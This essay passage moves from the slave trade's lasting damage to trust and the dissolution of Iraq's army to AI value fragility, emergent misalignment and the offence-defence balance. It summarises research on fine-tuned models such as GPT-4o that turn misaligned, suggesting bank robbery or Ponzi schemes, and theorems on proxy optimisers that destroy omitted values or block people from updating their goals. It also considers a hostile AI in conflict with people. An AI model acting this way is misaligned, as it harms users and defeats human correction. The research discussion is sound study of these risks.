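People who can't trust one another can make only limited use of their skills and knowledge. Gould thought trust was especially easy to destroy, and wrote that one impulsive murder can undo years of trust. The best-known study of a lasting loss of trust examines a much larger and slower process than a single murder.

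Between 1400 and the early twentieth century, slave traders took about 12.7 million people from Africa across the Atlantic, according to *Empirical Evidence on the Long-Term Impacts of Africa's Slave Trades* (Nunn 2011). At first, most captives came from wars and large raids. Later, people increasingly kidnapped and sold members of their own communities, partly to get guns to protect themselves. In the 1840s, a German missionary in Sierra Leone asked 144 former slaves how they had lost their freedom. About 40% had been kidnapped, and almost 20% had been sold by relatives or friends.

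*The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) tested whether this history still affects people. It combined estimates of how many people the traders took from each ethnic group with a 2005 survey of more than 21,000 people in 17 African countries. The survey asked how much people trusted their relatives, their neighbours, their local council, and members of their own and other ethnic groups.

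People whose ancestors' groups had suffered most were less trusting on all five questions. A large increase in exposure (one standard deviation) lowered trust in neighbours by about 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Exposure explained only around 1% of the variation in that answer, so the effect, though real, is little help in predicting how much any particular person trusts their neighbours.

Groups that already had little trust might have sold more people, and no survey from before the slave trade exists to check this, so Nunn and Wantchekon compared groups by their distance from the coast. African groups near the coast lost more people and trust less today. In Asia and Europe, where there was no comparable trade, living near the coast made no significant difference to trust.

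They then asked whether people had inherited mistrust from their families or were reacting sensibly to bad courts and dishonest officials around them. People who had moved helped to separate the two, since they had left their old surroundings but kept their upbringing. The history of a person's ethnic group mattered at least twice as much as the history of the place where they now lived.

The damage may still be healing. The slave trade lasted more than 400 years and had ended only about a century before the survey. For comparison, Nunn and Wantchekon cite a study estimating that the differences in political attitudes caused by Germany's 45 years of division would take another 20 to 40 years to disappear. Berggreen-Clausen and Gokmen find that the effect of the slave trade comes mostly from areas well suited to the tsetse fly, which spreads sleeping sickness, and from groups near the old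 trade route across the Sahara.

The study is therefore good evidence that damage to trust can outlast its cause by generations. It does not support Gould's claim that trust collapses in a moment, because this damage happened over centuries.

### The Iraqi army

Iraq's army was dissolved much faster, by a single order. On 23 May 2003, a few weeks after the American invasion, the occupation authority under Paul Bremer issued Order Number 2, which abolished the armed forces and the defence ministry. Hundreds of thousands of men lost their jobs but kept their military training, and many also kept their weapons. Some joined the insurgency, and former officers later helped organise Islamic State.

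The United States spent about $25 billion over the next decade on training and equipping new Iraqi forces. In June 2014 Islamic State attacked Mosul, the country's second-largest city, and took it in less than a week with, by most estimates, no more than about 2,000 fighters. The government had tens of thousands of soldiers and police there on paper, but far fewer in reality, because officers were collecting the pay of men who didn't exist or never turned up.

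By Mill's explanation, the result should have been better, because Iraq still had its experienced soldiers and plenty of money and equipment. But an army also depends on its members knowing who is in command and trusting the men beside them to stay and fight. Those relationships are hard to buy, and they can be lost even when the soldiers survive.

The order of 2003 does not fully explain the fall of Mosul. In the eleven years between them, the government replaced capable commanders with loyal ones and tolerated corruption on a large scale. Bremer has argued that there was little left to abolish, since most of the conscripts had already gone home and looters had stripped the barracks. He also argues that recalling the old army would have outraged the Shia and Kurds whom it had massacred. The damage was not permanent, and Iraqi forces retook Mosul in 2017 after nine months of fighting, with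 a lot of American air support.

The case is still a useful warning that a decision can be much harder to undo than to make. The order was easy to sign, but reversing its effects took many years and billions of dollars.

### Three arguments for caution

The Irish-born politician Edmund Burke made Gould's point two centuries earlier. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he wrote that rage and frenzy will pull down more in half an hour than prudence can build in a hundred years. His argument rests mainly on the limits of what reformers know. He thought that any one person's reason is small, while an old institution contains the experience of many generations, much of which nobody could put into words. A reformer who starts afresh throws that experience away without knowing what it was.

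This is close to random-change asymmetry, and it too applies only to things that some process has improved over time. A law that has been amended after visible failures may contain a good deal of experience, but one that merely suits the people in power may not. Burke also thought some change was necessary, because a state without the means to change lacks the means to preserve itself.

G. K. Chesterton, an English essayist, proposed a more limited rule in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away must first find out why somebody put it there. Once he knows, he may be allowed to remove it. The fence may still be bad, but failing to see its purpose is poor evidence that it has none.

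The first minimal bacterial genome failed, which supports Chesterton's rule against removing a fence before knowing why it was put up. But the team then learned which genes mattered by disrupting them at random. Removing a part is the most efficient way to learn what it does when there are thousands of spare cells, but not when the part is a country's only army.

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason for caution that applies even when we know what a change will bring. He argued that a valuable thing deserves to be kept because it exists and is valuable, even if something somewhat better could replace it. Suppose a town could swap its medieval bridge for a slightly more beautiful one, at no cost and with no risk. Someone who cares only about the total amount of beauty should accept the swap. Cohen thought that this person values only the bridge's beauty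 and not the bridge itself.

People clearly think this way about some things. Few parents, for example, would exchange their child for a slightly nicer one. It is less clear whether the same attitude makes sense for a tax system or a shipping company, and critics can reply that it is sentiment or that it favours whatever happened to come first. Cohen claimed only that existing value counts for something beyond the value of a possible replacement, not that it always takes priority. His argument does not depend on how quickly people can rebuild, so evidence about recovery times neither supports nor refutes it.

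### Harmful institutions last too

People can use all three arguments to defend institutions that nobody should want to keep. Nunn and Wantchekon mention experiments in India, done more than half a century after the caste system was legally abolished, in which people from low castes were less willing than people from high castes to punish someone who broke a norm of cooperation. Slavery lasted for thousands of years. Ending these complex institutions took long campaigns and sometimes wars, which is evidence against the view that destroying a social system is always easy.

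Destruction can also make building possible. Miguel and Roland note the economist Mancur Olson's argument that war may speed up later growth by breaking the power of groups that blocked useful reforms. By this argument, an institution's collapse is not always a loss to the people who lived under it.

Cohen dealt with part of this problem by limiting his conservatism to things that have value, and he did not want to conserve injustice. But people can still disagree about which institutions are unjust, and those who benefit from an institution are likely to see more value in it than those who suffer under it. Chesterton's rule has a similar gap, because it doesn't settle whether a fence should stay when the people it shuts out already understand its purpose.

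Keeping an institution in place while its defenders and critics study it can also harm people. Burke hated the slave trade, but in about 1780 he drafted a code to regulate it and phase it out, because he doubted that sudden abolition would work. In 1792 the House of Commons also voted for gradual abolition, but the House of Lords let the matter drop. Britain did not ban the trade until 1807, and in those fifteen years British ships carried more than half a million people into slavery.

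## Human values as the goal of a powerful machine

Defenders and critics of an institution can keep arguing about what is worth keeping and change their minds. A very powerful machine with a fixed goal might end that argument, because the future would then depend on what its designers managed to include in the goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full-time on the dangers of AI, thinks that leaving a single value out of the goal could make that future worthless.

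Yudkowsky set out this view in January 2009 in the essay *Value is Fragile*. Suppose a machine has nearly all human values but lacks the dislike of boredom. It might work out the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another machine might want the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they match anything real. It could spend eternity feeling that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. A third might make real discoveries but have no consciousness, so nobody would be there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky wasn't sure that such a machine is possible. He thought there was more than one value whose omission could be fatal, though he didn't think this was true of every value.

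LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares giving a machine human values to dialing a telephone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach a person who is 90% like their friend.

Complexity of value is the claim that human values take a lot of information to state. Yudkowsky's article *Complexity of value* illustrates it with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Few people would accept a large amount of one in place of all the others, and most of these things are hard to define. Value fragility is the further claim that a small error in stating human values ruins the outcome. If an exact description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, a machine with 950 of them might produce none of the value instead of 95% of it.

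Human values could be complex without being fragile, or fragile without being complex. A ten-digit telephone number is simple, with only about 33 bits of information, but it is fragile because one wrong digit is enough to misdial. A photograph of a face can take up millions of bytes, but people will still recognise the face if 5% of the pixels are wrong. Frankena's list is therefore good evidence that human values are complex but weak evidence that they are fragile.

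The error here is in a goal, unlike the damage to an existing thing in Gould's claim, so building faster offers no protection and only produces the wrong result sooner. The two ideas overlap at one point in Yudkowsky's essay, where he argues that if human values disappeared, nobody would be left who wanted to bring them back. The loss would then be irreversible for much the same reason as the loss of the moa.

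### What happens to the values left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use competition for resources to explain why a machine that ignores a value would destroy it instead of leaving it alone.

In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each one. Each attribute i has a lowest possible level, b_i. Resources are limited, so the state of the world, s, must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. The designers give the machine a proxy, a stand-in for the real goal, that depends on only some of the attributes. The first theorem is that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest level.

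To prove this, suppose the machine has reached its highest possible score in a state where some attribute omitted from its goal is above its minimum. It could then lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, and get a higher score, so its earlier score was not the highest possible.

For example, suppose a machine divides 40 units of water between a town's farms and one other use, and its goal mentions only the farms. At first the farms get x = 10 units and the other use gets y = 30. If the other use is ornamental fountains, the town's total benefit is √x + √y. If it is drinking water, which the farms can't replace, the benefit is x × y.

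| Water for farms | Water for the other use | Benefit if the other use is fountains | Benefit if it is drinking water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 97% of the best possible | 75% of the best possible |
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 10 | 97% | 75% |
| 39 | 1 | 81% | 10% |
| 40 | 0 | 71% | 0% |

In both versions, the incomplete goal is useful at first, and the machine does harm only after the farms have 20 units, but the omitted use ends up with nothing. A town without fountains still has 71% of the best possible benefit, while a town without drinking water has none. The first theorem therefore doesn't show that an incomplete goal leads to disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't claim that it does.

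Their second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete goal eventually takes utility below any given level. For any level of utility u, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility must be compact, which roughly means that if the machine pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u. At least one attribute omitted from the goal must also be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns help to bring about the loss, because as the farms get more water, each extra unit adds less utility there and each unit taken from the taps reduces utility more.

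Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they can easily measure only the first. Utility eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two of the four they include in the goal.

The model also suggests two ways to prevent this. One is to forbid the machine to change anything its goal doesn't mention, so that every gain in its score is a real gain. This is difficult when nobody has a full list of what to leave alone. The other is for people to keep updating the goal. At each step they name the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, and stop or switch when other attributes would add just as much. In the example, they would name the farms and stop at 20 units.

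Updating a powerful machine's goal works only if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from changing the goal. A wasteful machine might give up a huge amount of drinking water for a tiny gain in crops. The only safe choice then would be to switch it off at once.

A goal can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a machine that gets a large reward for reaching its real goal and a small one for reaching a state that is useful only as a step toward it. After reaching the real goal, the machine gets little reward for a long time before it can try again, so its average reward is higher if it stays in the intermediate state forever. Similarly, someone saving for a house might come to enjoy saving so much that they never buy one.

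### A goal that is almost right

A goal that leaves out a whole attribute is badly incomplete. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) asked whether a much closer match to human values would be safe.

They write f(x) for the value that people give to a state of the world x, and g(x) for the value that the machine gives to it. An optimiser is a process that, as its power k grows, concentrates probability on the states with the highest g. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which makes the probability of each state proportional to

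p(x) × e^(k·g(x))

where p(x) is the state's probability before any optimisation. A goal g is η-catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every optimiser, the expected value of f ends up at or below η as k grows without limit. It is fully catastrophic if η is the value of the worst state.

The first example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which together have four possible settings. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to turning one or the other, and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. The machine gives the first three settings the same values as people do, but gives the crash a value of 1. If all four settings are equally likely at first, the Boltzmann formula gives a 25% chance of a crash at k = 0, 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50.

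Cross and colleagues then suppose that the designers have a test which limits the share of states where the machine's values may differ from people's. If people consider no state perfect, the test can exclude every fully catastrophic goal only if it permits no errors. If people consider m states perfect and give at least three different values overall, a fully catastrophic goal has to be wrong about at least m + 1 states, so the test can permit m errors. This is a small share of the states if perfect ones are rare. For example, a junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, and if people considered ten of them perfect, the test could permit only ten errors.

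The result is worse in a continuous world. Suppose the test ensures that the machine's values rarely differ from human values by more than a small tolerance. Some fully catastrophic goal will still pass, however small the tolerance and however rare the exceptions. Such a goal can match human values almost everywhere but assign high value to a tiny region around the worst possible state.

These theorems show that bad goals can pass the test, but not how often they would. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call their spiked goal "not particularly natural". If somebody picked one of the four railway settings at random and replaced the machine's value for it with a random number between 0 and 1, perfect optimisation would lead to a crash only 2.5% of the time.

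However, random errors become much more dangerous when there are more states to search. Suppose a million states have true values spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the machine assigns random values between 0 and 1 to 1% of them and correct values to the rest. Some of those 10,000 random values will almost certainly be above 0.9, so the state the machine ranks highest will be one of its mistakes. That state's true value is 0.45 on average, the same as a state picked at random. AI researchers call this *extremal Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

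Optimising less hard helps a great deal. Cross and colleagues recommend considering designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. If it picks from the top 10% in this example, only about 2% of its choices are mistakes, and the average true value is about 0.85. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion. A sufficiently capable machine that maximises its proxy will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But with any amount of information, some proxy will improve on the present if the machine's capabilities are limited enough.

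A goal that is slightly wrong in every state is also much safer than one that is badly wrong in some. If the machine's goal g differs from human values f by at most 0.05 in every state, a machine that perfectly optimises g will reach an outcome that scores at most 0.10 below the best possible on f. But designers can test only some states, and a powerful machine may create situations unlike any they have tested.

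The third result in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* concerns a machine whose goal includes all the right attributes but trades them off differently than people would. Such a machine wastes nothing, since it ends up at a point where no attribute can rise without another falling, but people may dislike that point. For example, a machine running a restaurant, whose goal includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, could serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction completely.

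The same thing can happen with the water. If the machine's goal is 2x + y, it gives the taps nothing, although its goal includes them. If the goal is √x + 0.1√y, the taps count for much less, but they still get about 1% of the water, because each extra unit for the farms adds less to the total than the one before. So whether a goal has diminishing returns can matter more than how heavily it weighs each thing.

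### What counts as a small error?

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, doubts that the usual examples show much about machines that learn. In those examples, someone describes what is good and leaves out something very important, much as a person describing a face might forget to mention nostrils. A system trained on photographs also learns faces imperfectly, but most of the faces it draws have nostrils. Similarly, a machine that learned about human flourishing from many examples might get some details wrong without missing anything as important as consciousness.

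Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the examples may leave important questions open. If every good life in the training data belongs to a conscious person, a machine can't learn from the data whether consciousness is essential. Searching for the picture that scores highest as a face also differs from drawing a typical face, because the search can end with a picture that looks like noise to a person. Grace's comparison is therefore more reassuring about a machine that imitates good examples than about one that searches as hard as it can for the highest score.

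Grace also pointed out that the danger depends on how suddenly AI gains control. Many companies, political movements and individuals already have goals that don't quite match everyone else's, and laws and social pressure keep most of them in check. If AI spreads gradually, people can correct its mistakes as they appear. The outcome then depends on whether they can correct its goals faster than its influence grows, which is close to the condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derived for updating a goal safely.

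The AI researcher Alex Turner thought that much of this debate was about a question nobody had fully stated. In his view, fragility measures how much the value of the outcome changes when something else changes by a given amount. The question "is value fragile?" has no answer until somebody says what changes, by how much and what happens next. Fisher's model can give an answer for mutations because it specifies the size of the mutation and the shape of the landscape. In AI, the change might be an error in a maximiser's goal, or some bad examples in the training data of a machine that learns. The same wrong goal could also do different amounts of damage in a maximiser and a quantilizer.

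Turner's point explains how people can agree on the facts but disagree about whether value is fragile. They may each be right about the case they have in mind, since someone who imagines one machine suddenly taking over the world with a fixed goal will say that value is fragile, while someone who imagines many limited systems that people can adjust will say that it isn't.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers extremal Goodhart the closest thing to a formal argument for value fragility, but not a conclusive one, because it lacks an account of when or why two similar goals lead to different results. Extreme optimisation seems important to the argument. An assistant with slightly odd ideas of honesty and helpfulness would behave much like a normal one in everyday situations and differ mainly in extreme ones.

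Carlsmith also applies the argument to people. Some of his friends would be content with a future of blissful experiences that match nothing real, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a worthless future. Two people who both want to maximise pleasure may disagree slightly about which kind is best. If any difference in values is fatal under extreme optimisation, each should fear the other's ideal future almost as much as a universe full of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless outcome. By the same reasoning, people should even fear that reading a book or falling in love will change their own values.

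Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion and thinks many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. People's values might grow more alike if they had long enough to reflect, though Carlsmith warns that this is a convenient assumption for which nobody has yet given much evidence. Or value might be less fragile than the general argument implies, which would also be a reason to worry less about some AI systems.

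In Overcoming Bias' *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson raised the related objection that our descendants' values will change even if they never build a powerful AI. He had already disagreed with Yudkowsky in 2009, in the comments on the original essay, which are now in *What is human morals and metamorals?*. There he asked whether the universe had been extremely lucky to produce human-like values in the first place. Yudkowsky replied that it looks lucky only because we judge evolution's result by the values it gave us. He compared people who expect a good future by default to someone explaining why their lottery ticket will win, since good futures are a small fraction of the possible ones and poor aim is unlikely to reach them.

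Another commenter in that discussion argued that a dull universe requires a single agent with an overwhelming advantage, because competing agents couldn't relentlessly pursue one goal. Carlsmith notes that many people share this intuition, but he hasn't found a strong reason for it. Ten machines might divide the universe, and each might optimise its share as hard as a single machine would have. Competition would help more if some agents cared a little about what others want. As with the taps, even slight concern could leave people with a useful share of the resources.

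### Is a nearly perfect future a narrow target?

Yudkowsky asks how easily the future could become worthless. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how hard it would be to reach a future nearly as good as the best one possible. They argue that such a future is a narrow target, even for a society that has ended poverty, disease and war.

The value of the future may depend on many things at once, such as how people treat digital minds, what they count as a good life and how they use the resources of space. If the total value is the product of ten such factors and each reaches 90% of its best level, the total is only 35% of the best possible. A society that fell short in this way might not notice its mistake, just as many people in past societies saw little wrong with slavery.

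This argument depends mainly on multiplying the ten factors. If the total were their average instead, it would be 90%, and a nearly perfect future would be fairly easy to reach. The drinking water and the fountains differ in the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse call moral views "fussy" if they make the target narrow and "easygoing" if they make it wide. A view on which extra happy lives add less and less value can be fussy if it counts bad things separately and lets a small share of them cancel most of the good. Otherwise it might be easygoing, since a moderately large and happy civilisation would already be close to the maximum.

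Their claim is also weaker than Yudkowsky's, because missing the target does not make the future worthless. A future worth 35% of the best possible one could be much better than the present for everyone in it. Whether it counts as a tragedy depends on whether we compare it with today or with what people could have had.

### Bad conduct from narrow training

Experiments on trained models can do what Turner asked for, since researchers choose the change and measure the result. In one such experiment in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it a little further, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time when asked eight selected questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it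 did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended this result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each set of wrong advice made it broadly misaligned. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong.

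To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into simpler components called features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, which was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. They think GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that the narrow training strengthened a bad one, because such a character would give wrong advice, so the model also took on that character's other habits.

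*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports this with experiments on four models with publicly available weights. Adjusting single features in aligned models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought them back to almost normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

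### How quickly the models recovered

Wang and colleagues then tried to repair the model they had trained on insecure code. After 35 steps of training on secure code, which used 120 examples by their count, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, and that was a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, although the advice was unrelated to the insecure code.

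The repair took one-fiftieth as many examples as the damage, the opposite of what speed asymmetry would predict. The comparison isn't quite fair, because far fewer than the 6,000 bad examples may have been enough to cause the damage. The repair was also incomplete. After 180 steps, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to normal on a wider set of tests. The model given health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code.

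Later studies mostly agree that repair can be quick. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) combined twelve kinds of harmful training with twelve kinds of repair in each of three models. Misalignment was low after most of the repairs, even those that had little to do with the cause. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), misaligned models quickly returned to normal however long the harmful training had lasted. But models in the same study that had been trained to be safer also quickly lost that improvement when the researchers switched to unsafe examples, so a model that is easy to repair may be just as easy to damage again.

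Other attempts at repair did less well. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Without further training, the researchers then pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty. The model scored higher on an honesty test than it had before the financial training, but at least 20.8% of its answers were still misaligned. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on a narrow skill reduced the misalignment caused by two datasets but had no effect on misalignment caused by bad medical advice. The paper suggests that such training helps only where the harmful training had weakened the same skill.

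Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) raise the most serious doubt about quick repair in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again, partly to look for hysteresis. In the first results, about 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, and it then resisted the second round of bad advice.

But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and the second round of bad advice did misalign the model. The length of the answers had caused the apparent resistance, not anything the model had learned about good advice. Rao and colleagues used only one model and mostly one subject, so their result does not show that OpenAI's repair had the same flaw. It does show that counting examples is a poor way to measure how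 hard a model is to repair unless the good and bad examples are otherwise alike.

When repair is quick, it is probably because narrow training leaves most of the model intact. Developers spend months training a large model on text from which it learns, among other things, what people consider helpful or cruel. A few thousand examples of insecure code don't erase that knowledge. One surviving bacterium can quickly refill Bennett's flask of broth for the same reason.

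This also makes the complexity of human values seem less of an obstacle. The 120 coding examples contained no description of good conduct, so they must have steered GPT-4o back to something it had already learned. Inducing bad conduct also took little information. Wang and colleagues caused emergent misalignment in another OpenAI model, o3-mini, through reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer. So a model can learn human values in detail and still be easily trained not to act on them.

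These experiments are weaker evidence about value fragility itself. They measured answers to short questions, not the results of extreme optimisation, and the models did not resist repair. The researchers also knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and Wang and colleagues caution that light training may not fix other kinds.

Noticing the damage in time may be harder than repairing it. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic-persona feature had already become more active, but the tests still detected no misalignment.

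## Attack and defence: does new technology favour the destroyer?

The researchers who repaired GPT-4o had no opponent trying to corrupt it again while they worked. But in war, crime and computer security, one side chooses where to strike and the other tries to stop it, so the result depends on more than how quickly things break. A brick can smash a shop window in a second and a glazier needs a morning to replace it, yet most shop windows last for years. Shopkeepers fit shutters and have broken windows replaced, and the threat of arrest deters most would-be vandals. A popular recipe is even safer, because an attacker would have to find every copy to destroy it.

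The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to do damage compared with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. If an army needs $3 million of weapons to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance favours the defender by three to one.

### When more spending helps the attacker

A single ratio like this implies that $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that this is often wrong, and that the balance can shift simply because both sides spend more. They start from a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. They then raise A and D in proportion to see which side the extra spending helps.

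One of their examples is software with N security flaws. The attacker wants zero days, which are flaws the defender doesn't know about. Each side searches at random and finds one flaw per unit of effort until none are left, and the defender closes every flaw it finds. The expected number of zero days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part of the formula is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. The third column below shows the results for ten flaws and equal effort on both sides. The last column assumes that each side finds exactly the number of flaws expected for its effort.

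| Effort on each side | Share of flaws the defender missed | Expected zero days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

When the attacker and defender both search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero days. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, more searching by both helps the defender, because the attacker keeps finding flaws that are already fixed.

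The last column is less comforting, because an attacker who needs only one way in will almost certainly have one until the defender has found them all. The defender's work still makes attacks harder. The attacker needs two units of effort to find one zero day on average if the defender has spent five, and ten if the defender has spent nine.

Ground invasions follow the same pattern in a second model. Suppose a border has ten places where an army could break through, each with room for only one unit of attackers, and attackers need more than twice the defenders' strength at a place to succeed there. If each side has one unit, the defender can put only a tenth of a unit at each place, and most of the attacking force gets through. If each side has five, the defender can put half a unit at each place, and nothing gets through. In 1940 the Germans invaded France by going around the Maginot Line,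 a string of forts that France had not extended along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

When missiles are fired at a ship, spending may never reach the stage at which it helps the defender. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time, on average two missiles out of ten get through, and twenty out of a hundred. To stop them all, the ship would have to fire interceptors so densely that they would probably collide with one another first. Defensive drones might be able to stop them all because they can hover and coordinate, but nobody knows yet.

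The software model gives a hopeful long-run result because it assumes that the list of flaws is finite and that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. In practice, fixing flaws is often harder than finding them. In The Star's *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), a security researcher with early access to Mythos, Anthropic's powerful AI model, says that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The difficulty was checking them, deciding which mattered most and fixing them without breaking anything. If the defender in the example fixes only half of the flaws it finds, the expected number of zero days rises with effort, up to five, and never falls. Programmers also add new flaws to the list as they write new code.

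Automated searching could help defenders in another way if both sides use the same tool and it leads them to the same flaws. A defender who searches as hard as the attacker and promptly fixes the flaws found then leaves nothing to exploit, even if neither side searches much.

### Six centuries of war deaths

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) argues that people worry too much about new technology helping attackers. He points out that the share of the world's population killed in war each year varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s, and cyberattacks have neither died out nor overwhelmed the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with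 no noticeable rise in biological attacks.

His explanation is that attackers have to defend themselves too. An invader must hold the land it has taken, and hackers must keep other hackers out of their own computers, so a technology that makes attacks easier both helps and hurts them.

Tabarrok also argues that defenders spend in proportion to what is at risk. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any effective defence that cost less than losing its carriers. Accurate rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, and the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass.

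This argument implies a limit on how much an attacker can cost a defender, but the limit can be high. If the cheapest protection for the carrier costs $9 billion, the navy loses nearly the value of the ship even if nobody attacks it. Good computer security may cost a corner shop more than the shop earns. Defenders also need to know about a threat early enough to prepare, and a country may underspend on a defence that mostly benefits its neighbours.

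The argument also weakens Tabarrok's evidence. If people respond to better weapons by buying better protection, deaths could stay level even if the balance between attack and defence shifted a lot. Ben Stewart made a related point in a comment on the essay. Castles helped defenders until cannon could knock them down, and machine guns and barbed wire helped them again in the First World War. He thinks the data support the claim that such shifts don't dominate how often or how intensely countries fight, but not that the shifts are rare.

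Stewart and other commenters worried more about individuals than about states. A person who wants to kill as many people as possible, and doesn't expect to survive, has nothing to defend and can't be deterred. Another commenter noted that physicists have designed nuclear weapons far more destructive than any that governments built, and that governments had no sane use for them. We can't infer from past wars how much damage such weapons could do.

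Defenders can become more exposed even as they get faster, if attackers speed up more. Suppose a company used to take thirty days to install a software update, and criminals needed sixty days to exploit a newly announced flaw. If AI cuts the criminals' time to two days and the company's to ten, the company is now exposed for eight days, even though it installs updates three times faster.

### A temporary advantage can be enough

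In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replies that deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence, because strong defences can make wars long and bloody, as they did in the First World War. He suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, whereas the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago almost certainly controlled far less than 1%.

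O'Keefe also thinks the long-run average is the wrong measure. Stronger neighbours have conquered or wiped out many peoples in history, and it did not help those peoples that the conqueror's advantage later faded. This seems to me his most important objection, because such losses can be irreversible even if the balance returns to normal after twenty years.

In a conflict with people, the need to defend itself might restrain a hostile AI less than it would a human attacker. A machine might not need breathable air, so it could use weapons that would be suicidal for a human army.

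His last objection is that the worst wars have become deadlier. No war before 1600 killed more than 100 out of every 100,000 people in the world in a year, but several have since. A reader offered a different explanation. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population but barely affected the world total, because it was confined to a small country. Wars now involve more of the world at once, so the global death rate peaks higher even if they are no more destructive for the countries that fight them. But wars that involve everybody at once should still worry someone who fears a war that nobody survives, because they leave nobody outside to help rebuild, as the rest of Japan helped Hiroshima.

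### Different fields, different balances

The balance need not be the same everywhere. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, rate several fields separately:

| Field | Who has the advantage now |
|---|---|
| Biology | Attackers, strongly |
| Computer security | Attackers, moderately |
| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps attackers |
| Persuading one person | Depends on the situation |
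| Physical attacks | Depends on the situation |

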